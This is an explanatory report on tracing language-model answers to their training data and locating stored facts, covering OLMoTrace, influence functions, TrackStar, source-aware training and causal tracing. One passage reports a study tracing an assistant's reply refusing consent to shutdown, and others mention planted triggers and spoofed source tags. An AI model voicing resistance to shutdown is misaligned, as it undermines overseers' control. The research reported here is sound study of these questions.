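Ai2's Olmo family is the most useful example because Ai2 also offers OLMoTrace for it. For Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists separate downloads for the pre-training data and the data used in the two shorter training stages that followed. The newest release appears to be Olmo Hybrid, a family of 7-billion-parameter models that Ai2 (2026) announced in March. The models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward.

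IFM has published 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data and 380 checkpoints for K2-Horizon. For the later training stages, however, the K2-Horizon report lists only the programs that generated the data. Language models wrote much of that text, so running the programs again would probably produce different sentences. A user could not be sure of finding the exact examples that shaped an answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives Olmo 3, Olmo 3.1 and Apertus 89 points out of 100, and OpenAI's o3 6. The models rank differently by ability. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Swiss project behind Apertus, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that some early users called Apertus "unusable", and that version 1.5 is catching up but remains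 weak on key tasks.

K2-Horizon comes closer to the closed models. In IFM's own tests, its largest model beat GPT-5.6 Terra at using software tools and beat both Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna on a banking benchmark. Its main weakness was expert-level science. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among that month's closed models.

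Open models give many wrong answers for users to catch. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the 32-billion-parameter version scored 31.9 per cent on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Four open-weight models of similar size scored between 26.7 and 32.2 per cent.

### How OLMoTrace searches the corpus

Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace for the previous generation, OLMo 2. The training corpus of the largest OLMo 2 model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Data Phoenix reports that the tool also works with Olmo 3.1. OLMoTrace searches only for word-for-word matches.

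Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index made with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. The index is a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose the whole corpus were the sentence "the fair opened the tower":

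| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starts at word |
|---|---|
| fair opened the tower | 2 |
| opened the tower | 3 |
| the fair opened the tower | 1 |
| the tower | 4 |
| tower | 5 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other, so a program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The program checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for a trillion entries.

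Now suppose a model trained on this corpus answers "the tower opened the fair". The program looks up the whole answer and doesn't find it, but it would fall alphabetically between the suffixes "the tower" and "tower". The suffix that shares the longest opening with the answer must be one of these two neighbours. Here it is "the tower", so a single lookup has found the longest match starting at the answer's first word. The program repeats the lookup from each of the remaining words and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. That leaves "the tower", "opened the" and "the fair", which together cover the whole answer, even though the answer gets the event backwards.

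With a real answer, the program works on tokens and keeps only spans of whole words that don't run past a full stop or a line break. Liu and colleagues then process the spans in four steps:

1. **Filter.** The program multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the corpus and keeps the spans with the smallest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. If "of" made up one token in 50 and "the" one in 25, "of the" would score 1 in 1,250. Two tokens that each occurred once in a million would score 1 in a trillion. The program keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up, so an answer of 458 tokens gets 23.
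2. **Retrieve.** It fetches up to ten documents for each span, and picks ten at random if there are more.
3. **Merge.** It joins overlapping spans into one highlight and combines extracts from the same document.
4. **Rank.** It sorts the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards words shared with the question and answer, especially rare ones. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents and highlights.

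The user sees 80 tokens of each document and can open a longer extract of 500. Most documents from the pre-training data also come with the address of the original web page.

Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average, on a server with 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and no graphics processors. Disk speed limits the tool, because each token of the answer requires about 960 disk reads and the disks can perform up to 80,000 a second.

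*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes SimpleTrace, a faster tool similar to OLMoTrace. SimpleTrace processed 64 passages in 7.4 seconds, while a reconstruction of OLMoTrace took 141 seconds. Both tools found the source document for all 192 passages that the researchers had copied from three corpora, so exact matching is dependable when the wording comes straight from the corpus.

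Finding documents on the right subject is harder. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each document's relevance from 0 to 3, and the first documents shown averaged 1.82. About 37 per cent of them scored below 2, which means they were off the subject, too general or too thin to judge. A human expert who rated results from an earlier version of the tool gave the first documents an average of 1.90. The scale measures only whether the topic fits. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page about a symptom specific to that disease gets full marks even if its medical claims are wrong.

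The filter also largely determines how much highlighting a user sees. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens, so an entirely false answer starts with about as many matched spans as a true answer of the same length.

### The Space Needle answer

OLMoTrace highlights OLMo's sentence about 1962 as a single span. It shows ten documents, the most it retrieves for any span, so the corpus may hold more. The user can click the highlight, open a document and follow its address to the original page.

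The ten documents show only that people had already published the date. If one of them is from a museum in Seattle, that is a good reason to accept 1962. Ten anonymous travel blogs would be a weaker reason, especially if they copied one another.

The evidence is also one-sided, because OLMoTrace searches only for words that are in the answer. A page that gives a different year for the tower would not match the full sentence. A user could search with infini-gram directly and count how often the sentence appears with 1962 and with 1964. If the counts were, hypothetically, 40 and zero, the user would have learned more than from ten matches alone, because the second search could have found disagreement. The counts would still measure only what people wrote.

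### A true answer in different words

Suppose OLMo writes "Seattle's famous tower went up in time for the exposition of 1962". Hundreds of pages in the corpus may give this date, but none in these words. The tool might highlight "went up in time for the" and show pages that use the phrase about a barn and a circus tent, or it might highlight nothing in the sentence.

The user can't conclude anything about the date from the missing highlight. The filter may have dropped a match because its words were too common, and a claim spread over two sentences can never match as a whole because spans end at full stops. So a missing highlight is poor evidence that the model made something up.

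Small changes in wording can make an answer's source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names of variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method, on a scale where 100 means the true source always ranks first. The changed names had split the code into short fragments that many documents shared. Methods that compare sets of small fragments, called fingerprints, work better because one changed name leaves most of the set intact.

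The part of an answer that matters most to the user may have no match in the corpus. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgements that OLMo 2 made in several languages. Little of the text matched the corpus, and most of the matches were in the reasoning around the judgements, not in the judgements themselves.

Some developers deliberately make exact matches rarer. *Apertus*, the paper on the first version of the Swiss model, describes a training method called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out when scoring the model's predictions so that the model is less likely to memorise whole passages. This protects copyright holders and people named in the data, but a tool like OLMoTrace would probably find fewer long matches in the model's answers.

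A search by meaning would find more paraphrases. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Splitting the OLMo 2 corpus into passages of 200 tokens would produce 23 billion embeddings. At two kilobytes each, they would fill 46 terabytes, only slightly more than OLMoTrace's disks. But a sentence that dates the tower to 1962 and one that dates it to 1964 would also get very similar embeddings, so the search would return both. That might help the user notice the disagreement, but only if they read the passages.

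*DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model to name the dataset behind a response. In its tests, a method based on shared words failed to identify the source of any response on one set of questions with very short answers. For an answer about the Space Needle, the name of a dataset would be much less helpful than a page, and the model could also get the name wrong.

### A falsehood that many pages repeat

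Suppose the model writes "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon". Many websites repeat this false claim, and pages that correct it often quote the sentence in full. OLMoTrace counts both kinds of page as matches.

If 1,000 documents contained the sentence and 100 of them corrected it, ten documents picked at random would include no correction about a third of the time. The ranking doesn't help, because a page that repeats the myth is as relevant as one that debunks it. Ten matches may not be ten independent sources either. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in the pre-training data. The number of matches also depends partly on how a developer cleaned its data. IFM removed duplicates across its web sources, so the same popular claim could produce fewer matches in the K2-Horizon corpus.

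The user may conclude that the claim was in circulation before the model repeated it. Reading the extracts is still useful, because the claim might appear in one of them after the words "It is a myth that".

Synthetic text adds falsehoods that no website published. According to the K2-Horizon report, IFM left most of its synthetic pre-training data unverified. It did not check solutions to mathematical problems against reference answers or run the generated code. IFM argues that a document containing "2+2=5" has one wrong token, and that the model still learns something useful from the tokens around it. This may be a sensible way to train a model, but a user who found a wrong calculation word for word in that corpus might mistake another model's error for confirmation.

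### A false sentence made of matching pieces

Suppose that, in the middle of a longer answer, the model writes "The space needle was built for the 1964 World Fair". The words "The space needle was built for the" occur in the OLMo 2 corpus, because the true sentence begins with them. Assume that "was built for the 1964 World Fair" also occurs, on a page about a pavilion in New York, which held a World's Fair that year.

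These two spans overlap, and OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans. If both passed the filter, the user would see the entire false sentence under one highlight, even though no document contains that sentence. The highlight could appear in the strongest colour, because it takes the rating of its most relevant document, and a page about the Space Needle would probably rate highly.

A careful user could still find the mistake with the "Locate Span" button, which shows the part of the answer that a particular document contains. The user would see that one page matches the start of the sentence and another matches the end. The page about the tower would probably continue with "1962 World Fair", which gives the correct date. But a user who assumed that highlighted text was true would accept the wrong date.

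### From the match to the source

These cases show why Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as evidence for an answer. They also warn against treating matches as its cause, since OLMo may have learned the Space Needle's date from a paraphrase that the tool never retrieved. Influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected an output, would address causation more directly, but Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

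Ai2 is less careful in its publicity for Olmo 3. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, quotes its claim that users can trace the model's behaviours "back to the data and training decisions that produced them". The Decoder goes further, writing that users can trace individual reasoning steps to the exact data behind them, but a verbatim match can't establish that.

A user can follow a match to its source page and judge that page without knowing what caused the answer. Some matches have no source page, though, because they come from post-training examples or synthetic text. The corpus has one advantage over a web search, since it preserves the text as it was when the developer collected it, even if the owner has since deleted the page. However, a search engine also finds paraphrases, newer pages and pages that disagree with the answer, and it works for answers from closed models.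 It is the better tool for checking when the Space Needle was built.

The corpus is more useful for questions about originality. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, the model solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of the calculation appeared word for word in its post-training data. A teacher who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data would learn more from these matches than from a web search, although the model could have produced the same line without memorising it.

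Liu and colleagues say OLMoTrace can work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so OpenAI could show matches to ChatGPT users without releasing Astra's corpus. OpenAI would still have to decide which extracts to display, because the tool can expose copyrighted, personal or toxic text.

Liu and colleagues measured how fast OLMoTrace is and how relevant its documents are. They did not test whether using it helps people accept true answers and reject false ones. A fair test would include all the cases above and compare OLMoTrace with an ordinary web search, giving users equal time for each.

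## Can an answer be traced to the training examples that caused it?

A word-for-word match shows that a sentence was in the corpus, but OLMo might have written "1962" even without that sentence. To find out whether a page caused the answer, a researcher needs to know how the answer would have differed if the page had been left out of training. Training-data attribution methods estimate this difference. They use both the model's parameters and its training data, so for most deployed models only the developer could apply them to the whole corpus.

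### Leaving one example out

Consider a model that learns from five numbers, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and always answers with their mean, which is 10. The effect of each number is the difference between that answer and the mean of the other four:

| Number left out | Mean of the other four | Effect of the number on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | −2 |
| 4 | 11.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 11 | −1 |
| 8 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
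| 30 | 5 | +5 |

The 30 did most to produce the answer. The calculation comes out the same whether 30 was a careful measurement or a typing error.

Researchers call this leave-one-out influence, and it can miss a cause that occurs many times. Suppose a program answers with the date that most pages give, and ten pages give 1962 while two give 1964. Removing any one of the ten doesn't change the result, so each has an influence of zero, although together they produced the answer. In a language model, by contrast, each page can raise the probability of "1962" a little, but for a widely repeated fact the effect of any single page is probably tiny.

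Nobody can measure this effect directly for every document in a large corpus, because each document would need its own training run. Ai2 reported a cost of $2.75 million for Olmo 3. At that price, one run for each of the 3.2 billion documents in the OLMo 2 corpus would cost about $9 quadrillion.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s, replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on *N* examples. Call the best parameters θ*, and give one example, *z*, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters then shift slightly, by an amount Δ, which follows in three steps:

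1. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per parameter that shows how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At θ* the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise a small change would lower the loss further.
2. The extra weight adds ε∇L(*z*, θ*) to this gradient. The parameters have to move until the total is zero again.
3. The Hessian, *H*, is a table that shows how each entry of the average gradient changes as each parameter moves. A small move Δ changes the average gradient by *H*Δ. So *H*Δ + ε∇L(*z*, θ*) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇L(*z*, θ*).

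The last step is to choose a quantity *f* that describes the answer, such as the logarithm of the probability of "1962", and work out how much the shift changes it. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of *z* on *f* is

> *I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*)

The gradient on the training example, on the right, gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement, accounting for how much the rest of the corpus resists it. If the average loss curves four times as steeply along one parameter as along another, the same pull moves the first only a quarter as far. The gradient on the query, on the left, picks out the part of the movement that affects this particular answer. A long page about cooking may change the model a lot without influencing its answer about the date of the Space Needle.

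Leaving an example out means setting ε to −1/*N*. If the loss for the five numbers is half the squared error, the gradient on the 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, *H* is 1, and *f* is the answer. The influence is therefore 20, and the formula predicts that removing the 30 will change the answer by −20/5 = −4, from 10 to 6. The exact new answer is 5. The predicted change is too small by 1/*N* of the true change, which is a fifth here and would be a thousandth with a thousand numbers.

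### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training reached it, but neither is true for a large network. Many different settings can give an equally low loss, in which case *H* may have no inverse, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks, largely because of these two problems.

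Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with a closely related table and add a small constant along its diagonal, which guarantees that an inverse exists. These changes also alter the quantity being estimated, which becomes the effect of taking the finished model and giving *z* more weight, with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters or outputs. The calculation does not replay the training run, in which an early page may have changed what the model learned from thousands of later ones. They tested how well their method estimates the new quantity, but not how well that quantity represents what happened in training.

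### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

The largest model in that study had 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in the largest earlier application. Its Hessian would be a table of about 2.7 sextillion entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full table has a trillion entries, but the two smaller tables have two million together. EK-FAC then adds a correction with one number per parameter.

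The other step that takes a lot of computation is calculating the gradient on every candidate passage. The researchers calculated each gradient once and reused it for dozens of queries, and in some searches they first discarded passages that shared few words with the query. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pre-training corpus, and they covered only the feed-forward layers.

One test measured which training passages most influenced an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passages shared the reply's theme, and the top one was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew has to leave. Influence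 was also spread over many passages, which suggests that typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of them.

A passage had a significant influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. For a simple fact, this means a page saying "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 fair" could influence OLMo's sentence, while one saying "In 1962 Seattle opened the Space Needle" might have almost no effect, although both give the date.

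### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested whether the passage that most influences an answer is one that states the fact, as a user would expect. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. They then searched the whole corpus for the passages that most influenced the model's answers on 5,415 facts. A typical query was "Carleton College is located in the following country", with "USA" as the answer.

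Their method, TrackStar, is related to influence functions. It compresses the gradient on each passage to 65,536 numbers, scales it so that long passages don't dominate, and compares it with the gradient on the query. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods that don't use the model being traced. BM25, the formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, scores passages by the words they share with the query, and Gecko scores them by how similar they are in meaning.

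They scored each method in two ways. A separate language model judged whether any of the first ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of those passages and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts for which one of the top ten passages states the fact | Average rise in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points |
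|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The search methods were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the answer. In a second experiment on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences labelled in advance as stating the fact. This rules out the explanation that BM25 had merely picked poor examples.

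Many of the influential passages supported the answer indirectly. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was about an American professor whose first name is Alemayehu, which had apparently helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia. Another passage said that a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam, which is a fair reason to guess that his native language was Dutch. Some results were noise. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the top-ranked passage advertised a podcast about video games and comics.

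The one-step test may give the real cause of an answer a low score. If the model learned a fact thoroughly from a page early in training, another step on that page would change very little. Chang and colleagues suspect this happened with some very common facts. The test also favors TrackStar, because both measure a passage's effect on the finished model. The mismatch between the passages that state a fact and those that influence the model is therefore well established for further training, but less certain for the original training run. It also shrank as the models grew and saw more text, so it may be smaller in today's far larger models.

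The same study searched for the sources of the model's wrong answers to 1,592 queries. For 28.5 per cent of them, the corpus contained a passage that supported the "wrong" answer, and often the answer was defensible. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. For most of the rest, an auditor would find no false sentence to delete. The influential passages matched only part of the query, such as a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

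### Facts and reasoning

Attribution gives readers even less to check when an answer comes from reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

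The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. However, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample also included documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to at least one step.

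The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method for solving them. One set of questions asked for the slope of a line between two points. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of these questions included at least one that explained the calculation in code or formulas. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others too. A user who wanted to check a slope of 7 would be shown a few lines of JavaScript for calculating slopes, but would still have to do the calculation to confirm the answer.

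Ruis and colleagues note that ranking an entire corpus for one query would take about as much computation as pre-training. They therefore used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, which may have left out the documents that mattered most for reasoning. They think this unlikely, partly because the same documents kept recurring. They also ignored the influence of fine-tuning, although the models that answered the questions had been fine-tuned.

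### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters on small datasets where they knew which examples should matter. In one test, they mixed harmful instructions with harmless ones, prompted the model to give a harmful reply, and checked whether each method traced the reply to the harmful examples.

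Three gradient-based methods identified harmful training examples at least 92 per cent of the time on Meta's Llama 2 when half of the examples were harmful, but the best of them succeeded only 7.3 per cent of the time when 8 per cent were harmful. A much simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce similar activations, succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. It also did better at sorting examples by emotion or grammar and at finding planted triggers, though all the methods did well on arithmetic.

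This is strong evidence against using those three methods to find rare bad examples in fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence about pre-training. None of the three was EK-FAC. The researchers also assumed that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the reply, and the case of the professor called Alemayehu shows that influential examples need not resemble the reply. They partly answered this objection by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method had selected. The activation method's selection worked better on two of three datasets.

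Their explanation of the failure is less convincing than their results. They found that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance, 0.13 on their scale, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. They argue from this that changes in parameters are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. But influence functions also use the direction of the change, through the gradient on the query, and two equally long moves in different directions can have very different effects on an answer. They also describe the training loss as strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), an assumption that Grosse and colleagues rightly do not make for large networks.

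Ruis and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. When they removed the fine-tuning documents that EK-FAC ranked as most influential and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by a simpler comparison of gradients. This test comes close to the leave-out definition, but it applies to groups of documents used in fine-tuning. A comparable test for single pages in pre-training would take too much computation.

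More recent research tries to deal with these problems. Trajectory-based methods use checkpoints from throughout a training run, so they can credit a page with what the model learned from it early in training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines sources of error in these methods, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests them on models still acquiring a capability. Outsiders can use these methods only if the developer publishes checkpoints, as IFM did for K2-Horizon.

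New benchmarks also give researchers known answers to check attribution methods against. For the benchmark in *DataDignity* (2026), nine open-weight models received further training on fabricated encyclopaedia articles. The models could not have learned the invented contents anywhere else, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right article, even when they reword the question. Sources are much harder to isolate in pre-training data, where hundreds of pages may give the same date. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, whether attribution helps developers choose training data. It argues that attribution is distinctively valuable for explaining why some data worked, since the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

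### Training a model to name its sources

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, concludes that training loses the link between an answer and its sources unless developers take steps to keep it. For example, they can teach the model to name a source along with its answer.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to follow each answer with the identifier of its source document. They used 100,000 short documents about fictitious people and made each identifier from the first letters of the surnames in the document. They put the identifiers into the training text, then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents, with the right identifier after each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half. For example, when asked where Lora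 Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and add "bro-goo-aus-joh".

Placing the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked badly. Repeating it after every sentence worked better but increased the training text by about 80 per cent. With this method, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its first-choice identifier was right for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers. A less resource-intensive variant, in which the model reproduces the rest of the document before giving its identifier, worked to some extent.

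More than half of the correct answers therefore came with the wrong source. The software let the model produce only identifiers that existed, so a wrong citation would look like a right one. The task was also easier than real citation because each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that stated a fact was also the only place the model could have learned it. The date of the Space Needle, however, appears on many pages, and a model could cite one that states it correctly without having learned it there. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources that developers consider reliable, such as Wikipedia, which would at least give the user a good page to read.

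*DebugLM* trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on five datasets and gave each dataset a single tag. When a developer puts a special marker before a question, the model adds one of these tags to its answer. The tag named the right dataset about 96 per cent of the time for both models. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier with no access to the model's internals did slightly better, at about 98 per cent.

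The five datasets covered different subjects, including invented authors, medical advice and dangerous scientific knowledge, so a program could often guess the right dataset from the topic. The researchers tried to rule this out by converting two datasets into multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with a single letter. Methods that matched the answer against the datasets became much less accurate, while the model's tags stayed accurate. But the model could still read the question, so it may have chosen the right tag from the question's topic.

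The dangerous-knowledge dataset gives a stronger reason to doubt that the tags identify causes. Qwen answered 77.1 per cent of the test questions correctly before training on that dataset and 78.2 per cent afterwards. It must already have known most of the answers, presumably from its original pre-training, yet it tagged every one of them with the dataset. The tag therefore shows which dataset a question resembles, even if the model learned the answer elsewhere.

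Such a tag can still help a developer. If a model starts giving dangerous medical advice and nearly all the bad answers carry the same dataset's tag, the developer has good reason to check that dataset first. They could then remove it, repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the problem goes away. An outsider has less reason to trust the tag, because someone could train a model to give false ones, a risk that *DebugLM* calls "tag spoofing". It is also unclear whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

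### What an attribution score would tell a user

A perfect attribution tool would show users which training pages caused an answer, but not whether the answer was true. For the Space Needle answer, it might list a museum page, three travel blogs and a list of world's fairs, with the amount each had raised the probability of "1962". If the model had written "1964" instead, the tool would have produced a similar list with equally high scores, headed by the pages that caused the mistake. The formula contains the probability of the words and the loss on each page, and neither depends on when the tower was built.

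The user would still have to judge the pages. Ordinary search results may be more useful for that, because Chang and colleagues found that BM25 retrieved a passage stating the fact far more often than TrackStar did.

Knowing what caused an answer is more useful to someone who already knows the answer is wrong. Ai2 suspected that post-training examples gave its model the false cutoff date. A reliable attribution score would have strengthened that suspicion, and could have identified examples that implied the date without stating it.

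A user might also be able to tell from the top-scoring passages whether the model was guessing. If they merely share a first name with the person in the question, it probably was, which is a good reason to look the answer up. The answer may still be right, as it was when the model was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died.

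## How do researchers look for the place where a model stores a fact?

Attribution methods trace an answer back to training pages. Localisation instead searches inside the model for the parts that carry or produce a given fact, such as those that make OLMo write "1962". It requires access to the parameters but not to the training corpus.

Most of this research uses facts made up of a subject ("The Space Needle"), a relation ("is in the city of") and an object ("Seattle"). Researchers give the model the subject and the relation and see whether it supplies the object. They usually choose facts that the model gets right, so their results explain more about how a model recalls facts than about how it makes them up.

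### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer. Each of these layers has two tables of parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the tables as a memory made of many pairs. Each pair has a key, from the first table, and a value, from the second. Let *x* be the list of numbers for one token, and *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* the key and value of pair *i*. Leaving out minor terms, the layer adds this to *x*:

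> Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *kᵢ*) *vᵢ*

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a high number when the lists match. The function *f* turns negative numbers into zero.

Take a single pair, with invented numbers. Suppose the list at the end of "Space Needle" is (3, 1) and the key is (1, −1). The match is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. If the value is (0.2, 1.5), the layer adds twice that, (0.4, 3.0), and the list becomes (3.4, 4.0). If a high second number makes "Seattle" more probable later, this pair has helped the model produce the tower's location. For "sewing needle", the list might be (1, 3), which gives a match of −2. The function *f* turns that into zero, so the pair adds nothing.

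Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, that has 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They picked 160 pairs at random and found the 25 training passages that best matched each key. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often just ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

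The evidence about the values is weaker. In up to 3.5 per cent of key-value pairs in the upper layers, the value's top-ranked word was the word that came next in the passage that best matched the key. That is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but in most pairs the two words differed.

For a typical text, between 10 and 50 per cent of the pairs in a layer are active at once, so the word "memory" may also suggest something tidier than what happens. In at least 68 per cent of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual pair. A fact can therefore depend on hundreds of pairs, none of which gives the answer by itself. Researchers still interpret the pairs as memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that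 researchers train to split activations into parts people can understand.

### Causal tracing

The patterns in the keys do not show which parts of a model produced a particular answer. To find out, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, damaged a model's activations and then repaired them one at a time. They call this causal tracing, and one of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They run the model three times:

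1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model has now lost much of the information about which subject the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise, but at one token in one layer they put back the activations from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

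If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activations carried information that the answer depends on. The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to map the prompt.

The indirect effect of an activation is the rise in the right answer's probability when the researchers restore it:

> indirect effect = probability in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

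Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.80 in the clean run to 0.10 in the corrupted run, a loss of 0.70. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of "Space Needle" raises the probability to 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.45, or 64 per cent of the loss. Restoring the same layer at "is" raises it only to 0.12, an indirect effect of 0.02. The indirect effects of different activations can add up to more than the total loss, because restoring one activation also repairs later ones.

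Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0 per cent in the clean runs and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted ones. They found two places where restoration helped most:

- **A late site,** at the last token of the prompt in the final layers. This is unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction from those activations.
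- **An early site,** at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Its average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points, around layer 15. The paper's appendix gives a smaller rise at the same place, about 6.5 points.

They then tested the feed-forward and attention layers separately. Restoring the output of a single layer of either kind did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the early site, the feed-forward layers had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention layers. Attention mattered more at the late site. They could therefore locate a fact only to within a band of layers covering about a fifth of the model.

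A further test supports the role of the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues again restored activations at the subject, but kept the output of the feed-forward layers there in its corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped. Restoring layers above the middle still worked, which suggests that the feed-forward layers have their effect before that point. Doing the same with attention did not produce this pattern.

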